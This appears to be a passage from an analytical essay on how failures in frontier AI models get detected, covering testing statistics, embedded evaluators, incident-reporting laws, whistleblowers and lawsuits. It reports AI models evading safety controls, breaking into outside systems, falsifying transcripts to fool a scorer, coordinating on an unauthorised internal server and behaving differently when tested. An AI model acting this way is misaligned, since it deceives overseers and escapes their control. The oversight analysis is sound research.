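Some testers have declined to draw conclusions from their results. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of a set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment for the same kind of reason. The older record has no close equivalent because, although vendors chose tests that made their systems look good, the systems themselves did not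 respond to being tested.

### What a clean test can rule out

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and the model never misbehaves. If it misbehaves at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

So at 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. This estimate uses what medical researchers call the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced. If the public has 100 million conversations a day with the model, that rate would mean 30,000 cases a day.

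| Independent tests without a failure | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence | Cases a day in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But Anthropic's internal monitoring did find Mythos 5.1 getting around safety controls, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. A behaviour with a rate of exactly 0.01% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests.

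Someone would still have to recognise and report each of the 30,000 cases. If one user in 100 recognised the problem and one in ten of those reported it, the developer would get 30 reports a day among all its other complaints.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent, but developers often write many versions of a few scenarios. Anthropic's withheld Haiku tests were variants of only three scenarios. Suppose 10,000 tests consist of 100 versions of each of 100 scenarios, and whether the model misbehaves depends entirely on the scenario. The developer has then effectively run only 100 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 0.03% to about 3%.

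The older record is a poor guide to how much testing is enough for frontier models. Epic's sepsis model and Michigan's MiDAS were wrong so often that an independent check of a few hundred cases would have exposed either before launch. A few hundred tests of a frontier model could easily miss a behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations.

There are ways to learn more from a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability $p$ that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if the model's first answer is harmless. They convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, and look at the queries with the highest scores. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then in this upper range

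$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

This weakens the case for expecting long lags, because a developer can anticipate some failures before anyone encounters them. But the method relies on test queries being similar to those users will send. A factor of ten is also a wide margin, since it can be the difference between 3,000 and 30,000 cases a day.

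### Quiet use as evidence of safety

Evaluators can also learn from what happens after release. In its March 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the public had been using the model "for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

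How much a quiet period is worth depends on how likely a fault was to become public during it. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous fault. Let $q$ be the chance that such a fault would have caused a publicly known incident by now. After a quiet period, the chance of a fault falls to

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-q)}{1-0.1\,q}.$$

The chance of a fault falls to about 1% if $q$ is 90%, but only to about 9% if $q$ is 10%. There was little public complaint about Horizon in its first ten years because the subpostmasters who complained didn't know about one another. So $q$ was low, and the lack of public complaint was almost no evidence that Horizon worked.

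Heavy use can't make up for poor reporting. At 100 million conversations a day, a model has 1.4 billion conversations in two weeks. If the public would hear of every failure, two weeks without a reported failure would put an upper limit of about 2 in a billion on the failure rate. If the public would hear of only one failure in a million, the upper limit would be about 2 in 1,000, which is weaker than the limit from 10,000 tests without a failure. *Missing data as data* makes the same point about crime. If 99% of a population answers a survey and nobody reports a burglary, burglary is probably rare, but the lack of reports is much weaker evidence if only 10% answer.

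METR's inference is therefore stronger for dangers such as a dramatic new ability, which would probably become public within weeks because users like to show off what a new model can do. METR used similar reasoning about Opus 4.6 in May 2026. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show that the model couldn't automate research and development in any domain, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was very low, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field (METR, 2026).

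Public use without visible problems is much weaker evidence against hidden sabotage. The dangers METR reviewed included a model planting weaknesses in code to help later models, or corrupting later models' training data. A model could do either inside Anthropic without any public sign for months.

At the time of the review, nobody knew that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. This doesn't contradict METR's statement, which concerned the released model in public use. METR had also warned that other misaligned behaviour might have gone undetected, and its main disagreement with Anthropic was about whether the company's tests were sensitive enough. But the case shows that the lack of a known incident is weak evidence that none has happened.

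In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but wanted to reflect its uncertainty after the summer's incidents. It had presumably been more confident before partly because it had no such incidents to explain.

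Reliability engineers have studied evidence from past operation for decades. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes changes in how people use a system as a major challenge for every safety argument based on such evidence. For example, weeks without incident while Opus 4.6 worked as a coding assistant would be weak evidence that the same model could safely run a laboratory.

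*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows mathematically that a long run without failures can even lower a cautious assessor's confidence. Such a run is consistent with a reliable system, but also with one whose failures come in clusters that haven't started yet. The paper concludes that this kind of testing is futile unless assessors have a certain degree of confidence before it begins. For a frontier model, that confidence would have to come from the tests that METR thought might be too insensitive.

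It is also unclear how much of a model's record applies to its successor. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) notes that engineers often reuse all the old evidence or none of it, and proposes giving it partial weight. For failures that have been repaired, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. A developer that followed both would give its new model only partial credit for the old one's months without incidents, but would count the old one's incidents in full until tests showed an improvement.

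In its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) left out most of the evidence from Claude Opus 4's public use so that its argument could also apply to later models. The argument therefore relied less on one model's uneventful record and more on tests before release.

### The best case against the analogy

Researchers who reject the analogy can argue that the lags were long because outside investigators had to get scores and records from someone else. A frontier developer already holds the transcripts, so its staff might need only a few days to answer a question that took outsiders years. Anthropic found three incidents the day after it began looking.

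People who doubt that the older record applies to frontier models can also argue that the failures that stayed hidden longest were mostly statistical, whereas a break-in by a model is visible in one transcript, just as a false debt is obvious to the person told to pay it. Developers have also expanded their monitoring within months of learning that it was inadequate, while Britain's Post Office defended Horizon for years.

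This is a strong reason to expect shorter lags when a model does something blatant and the developer keeps and searches the transcript. It is a weaker reason when a frontier model's failures are themselves statistical. If a model gives slightly worse medical advice to women, or puts slightly less effort into safety research than into other work, each transcript may look normal. Someone would have to suspect the problem and then compare thousands of transcripts to find it.

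The case also doesn't cover models that people download and run on their own computers, because the developer has no transcripts to search. It hardly applies when an employer uses a frontier model to rank job applicants or a benefits office uses one to pick out suspicious claims, because the model is then part of a high-stakes system like those in the older record. The employer won't learn how the rejected applicants would have performed, and the applicants may never learn that a model ranked them. For these uses, it is reasonable to expect that failures will take several years to find unless the operator tests the system on the task it is used for.

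## Who is now in a position to catch failures in frontier models?

The outsiders who exposed older failures had data that the vendor or operator could no longer withhold, and they could publish what they found. Most were independent of the organisation they examined, and some could rely on a court or an inquiry to order it to hand over records. Nobody outside a frontier developer has all these advantages today. Outsiders with the best access need the developer's permission for it, and those who can publish freely see little more than ordinary customers do.

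### METR's staff inside Anthropic

The nonprofit METR has the deepest access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require some redactions.

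Evaluators inside the company can look for problems that arise before release. Outside testers used to get a model only when it was nearly finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the staff and procedures around a model. An evaluator who tests only the model can't learn whether anyone responds to alerts from its monitors.

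The best evidence of how these terms work in practice is a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, roughly half the time lawyers spent on Idaho's care formula. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

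METR says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose the redaction, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusion. The published evidence is also quite uncertain. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other ways of doing the analysis give 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny.

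A British House of Commons committee has since asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company would not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

### Do evaluators disagree with developers in public?

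METR has done so at least twice. The first time was in May 2026, when METR found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because its models had become too capable for most of its tests of how well they work on their own. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and that its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI had probably caused most of the increase.

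METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had not had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It published both its original review and a version that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, and it recommended the original to readers. This kept a public record of the mistakes, which a developer could otherwise have corrected before anyone outside saw them.

The second disagreement concerned Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's access to the private version of the report made a clear difference. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version described the acceleration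 from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. Someone who read only the public version would have thought Anthropic more certain than it was.

Both reviews criticised Anthropic's reasoning but accepted its conclusion that the risk was low. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if METR judged a model too dangerous to keep using and Anthropic disagreed.

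METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which they operate without the company's permission, but could not make these deployments hard to shut down. METR published the report in May, the month agents at OpenAI began using an internal server as a message board without authorisation. The general warning was timely, but METR had studied an earlier period and could not have pointed OpenAI to that server.

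### Evaluators whose access depends on the developer

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

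METR has refused payment and published criticisms, which suggests that these ties haven't stopped it from reporting unwelcome findings, but this doesn't address the objection about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't choose to end its supervision.

Government testers can also depend on a company's consent. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together.

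### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Their access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining the company's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set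 its own priorities within the agreed access, and its task includes finding failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

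Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was due to begin a six-week pilot in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes unusually strict limits. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that exist only inside the company. That restriction could keep a lot from the public, since many of the 2026 incidents happened in internal tests. Transluce will give its complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes to it directly. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

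Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less of an independent check.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That could discourage an employee who knows about an ignored alert from contacting Apollo. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships,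 and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

OpenAI can also delay bad news. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company's tests are poor.

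### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It told METR that the November redactions covered information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, since a faster race would leave every company less time for testing. Customers' privacy is another reason to withhold information, because the transcripts of a popular chatbot contain medical questions, business plans and confessions.

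More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September. The letter allows redactions that protect privacy, security, public safety and critical intellectual property, but calls for a time limit on the redaction process. It also calls for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk staff, private conversations with employees, and protection from retaliation, including funding that doesn't depend on flattering results. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to meeting the condition on access, while the OpenAI pilots fall short.

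Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, raises a more basic objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), which argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An auditor can check a company's accounts confidentially because accountants agree on how to check them. When experts don't agree on methods, other researchers need to see the evidence so they can find mistakes and develop standards.

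Earlier cases support part of each argument. Idaho called its care formula a trade secret, and the state's poor use of its data became clear only after a court made it reveal the formula. But experts in such cases can often work under a promise of confidentiality. A developer could likewise let a second team or a parliamentary committee read the evidence in private, instead of publishing everything or trusting one evaluator. White's letter did not offer the Commons committee that option.

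### Laws that require developers to report incidents

California, New York and the European Union have laws that oblige developers of the largest models to report some incidents to a public authority.

| Law | Applies from | What the developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority such as the police |
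| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Incidents similar to those in California's law | 72 hours | The state |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

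The Californian law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$.

SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and so does the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if the risk was one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The last kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

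It is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach would qualify. It injured nobody, but some of the agents falsified parts of their transcripts to fool an automatic scorer. OpenAI could argue that this didn't materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Europe's voluntary code seems a better fit, because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model.

Neither law would have revealed the breach sooner. The deadlines start when the developer finds out, and OpenAI announced its agents' role within about a day of linking them to the breach at Hugging Face. Anthropic could not have reported its January 2026 break-in before August because it didn't know about it.

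Incident reports in California are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027, so there is no official public count yet. Members of the public may also report incidents to the office, including companies that an AI agent has attacked. New York's duty to report hasn't begun.

The EU has the strongest powers. The European Commission can demand documents from a developer, get access to a model to evaluate it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are closer to a Royal Commission's than METR's are. But the European Commission has been able to use them only since August, and the AI Act generally requires it to keep what it learns confidential.

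### Employees who raise concerns

Employees can know about a failure long before any report is due. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. The law does not specifically protect an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside safety organisation.

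That gap matters for a dispute at OpenAI. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), they had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face breach. In an open letter of October 8, they denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026).

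AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that the three researchers accused OpenAI of firing them for warning about AI's dangers. OpenAI denies this and calls their conduct a "significant breach of trust". The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious about talking to outsiders, including the assessors who arrived weeks later. Von Arx told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and assessors will find fewer of those if staff are afraid to talk.

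European law goes further. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It also protects people who go public when they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or after the authorities have failed to act on their report. This could help someone who works for a developer in Dublin or Paris, but most frontier training happens in the United States.

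### Testing without permission

Anyone with an account can test a released model, but a developer may suspend the account of someone who tries to make the model misbehave. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed legal and technical protections for researchers who act in good faith and report what they find. The legal protection would be a promise by developers not to sue them. The technical protection would stop developers from closing their accounts for the research, and an independent body such as a university could help decide who qualifies for it.

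Developers reasonably worry that attackers will pose as researchers, since a request for help with a cyberattack looks the same whoever sends it. To address this, the proposal protects only researchers who follow rules on disclosure and avoid causing harm. A company can check this more easily afterwards than when the request arrives.

A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) called for a standard report form, for developers to accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and for a central body to pass reports to every company affected. The central body would help because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so if a researcher tells only one developer, the rest may stay vulnerable. Older software rarely had this problem to the same degree.

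Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. This practice worked in 2023, when researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published in November. They didn't need OpenAI's internal records to find the flaw or its permission to publish.

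The same kind of access is enough to find some statistical failures. A researcher could use the Rotterdam reporters' method on a chatbot by sending it thousands of pairs of medical questions that differ only in the patient's sex and comparing the answers. But outside testers can't see how models behave in training runs and internal tests, where the known break-ins of 2026 happened.

### Databases and journalists

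Incident databases let the public report harm, and they can list it without the developer's consent. But they over-represent sudden, visible events, and they can record an incident inside a laboratory only after someone discloses it. They are more useful for spotting similarities between separate cases, such as the self-harm conversations, and for preserving cases after news coverage ends.

Journalists can get internal documents that databases lack. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal rules allowing its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. An outside tester might have noticed the same behaviour but could not have shown that the company had approved it. Such stories depend on a source willing to take the risk, and California law offers little specific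 protection for an employee who leaks such a document.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

A person harmed by a chatbot often starts with a record of what it said, which is better evidence than the claimants in the older cases had. A family whose benefits stop because of a fraud score has no comparable record. After Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, his parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone. They sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint quotes the conversations at length and alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but did not stop the exchanges.

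One family's transcripts can't show how often a model behaves this way or what the company knew, but legal discovery sometimes can. In January 2026, a court made public internal Meta messages that New Mexico's attorney general had obtained while suing the company. In them, safety staff objected to plans for romantic chatbot companions that minors could use. Meta accused the state of choosing documents selectively, which is a fair concern about any record selected by one side in a lawsuit.

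Courts can also order a developer to hand over large numbers of transcripts. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A sample that large would contain about 2,000 examples of a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. But the publishers' lawyers want the conversations so they can look for copied articles, and the court's confidentiality rules restrict other uses.

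Lawsuits can also end before much evidence becomes public. In January 2026, Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle a case over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida, along with several similar suits. The settlements let the families avoid a trial, but a trial might have made more evidence public.

### How the routes compare

| Route | What people can see | Who learns of a failure | Speed | Publication against the developer's wishes |
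|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, data and staff | Anthropic, then the public | Weeks or months | Conclusions, but not redacted evidence |
| OpenAI's assessors | Selected models, records and staff | OpenAI, then the public | Weeks or months, plus any delay | Findings after redaction; nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |
| Reporting laws | What the developer has noticed and must report | A public authority | One to 15 days after discovery | Mostly confidential |
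| Employees | What they encounter in their work | Managers or authorities | At any time | Protected in the EU under some conditions |
| Outside testers | Released models | The developer, then the public | Often 90 days after reporting | Yes, at the risk of losing an account |
| Journalists and databases | Leaks, users' accounts and public records | The public | Days to years | Yes |
| Lawsuits | Records that a court orders the developer to produce | The parties, and the public if the court unseals them | Months or years | Only what the court makes public |

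The routes cover different failures. Embedded evaluators are well placed to find a case like Anthropic's January 2026 break-in, which someone could discover only by going through transcripts. But six people can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so they too depend on automatic searches and on the developer having kept records.

If a chatbot gave women slightly worse medical advice, an evaluator looking for sabotage would probably miss it, and so would each woman who asked. Outside testers could find it by asking pairs of questions that differ only in the user's gender. They could publish the result without permission, but no law would automatically require the developer to fix the problem.

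Failures in products built on frontier models may be the hardest to find. When an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, METR's access to the developer doesn't include the employer's hiring records. The applicants can't test the employer's instructions to the model, and ranking someone lower is not an incident under SB 53. The applicants' most promising route may still be a lawsuit like the one against Workday, though that case has been slow.
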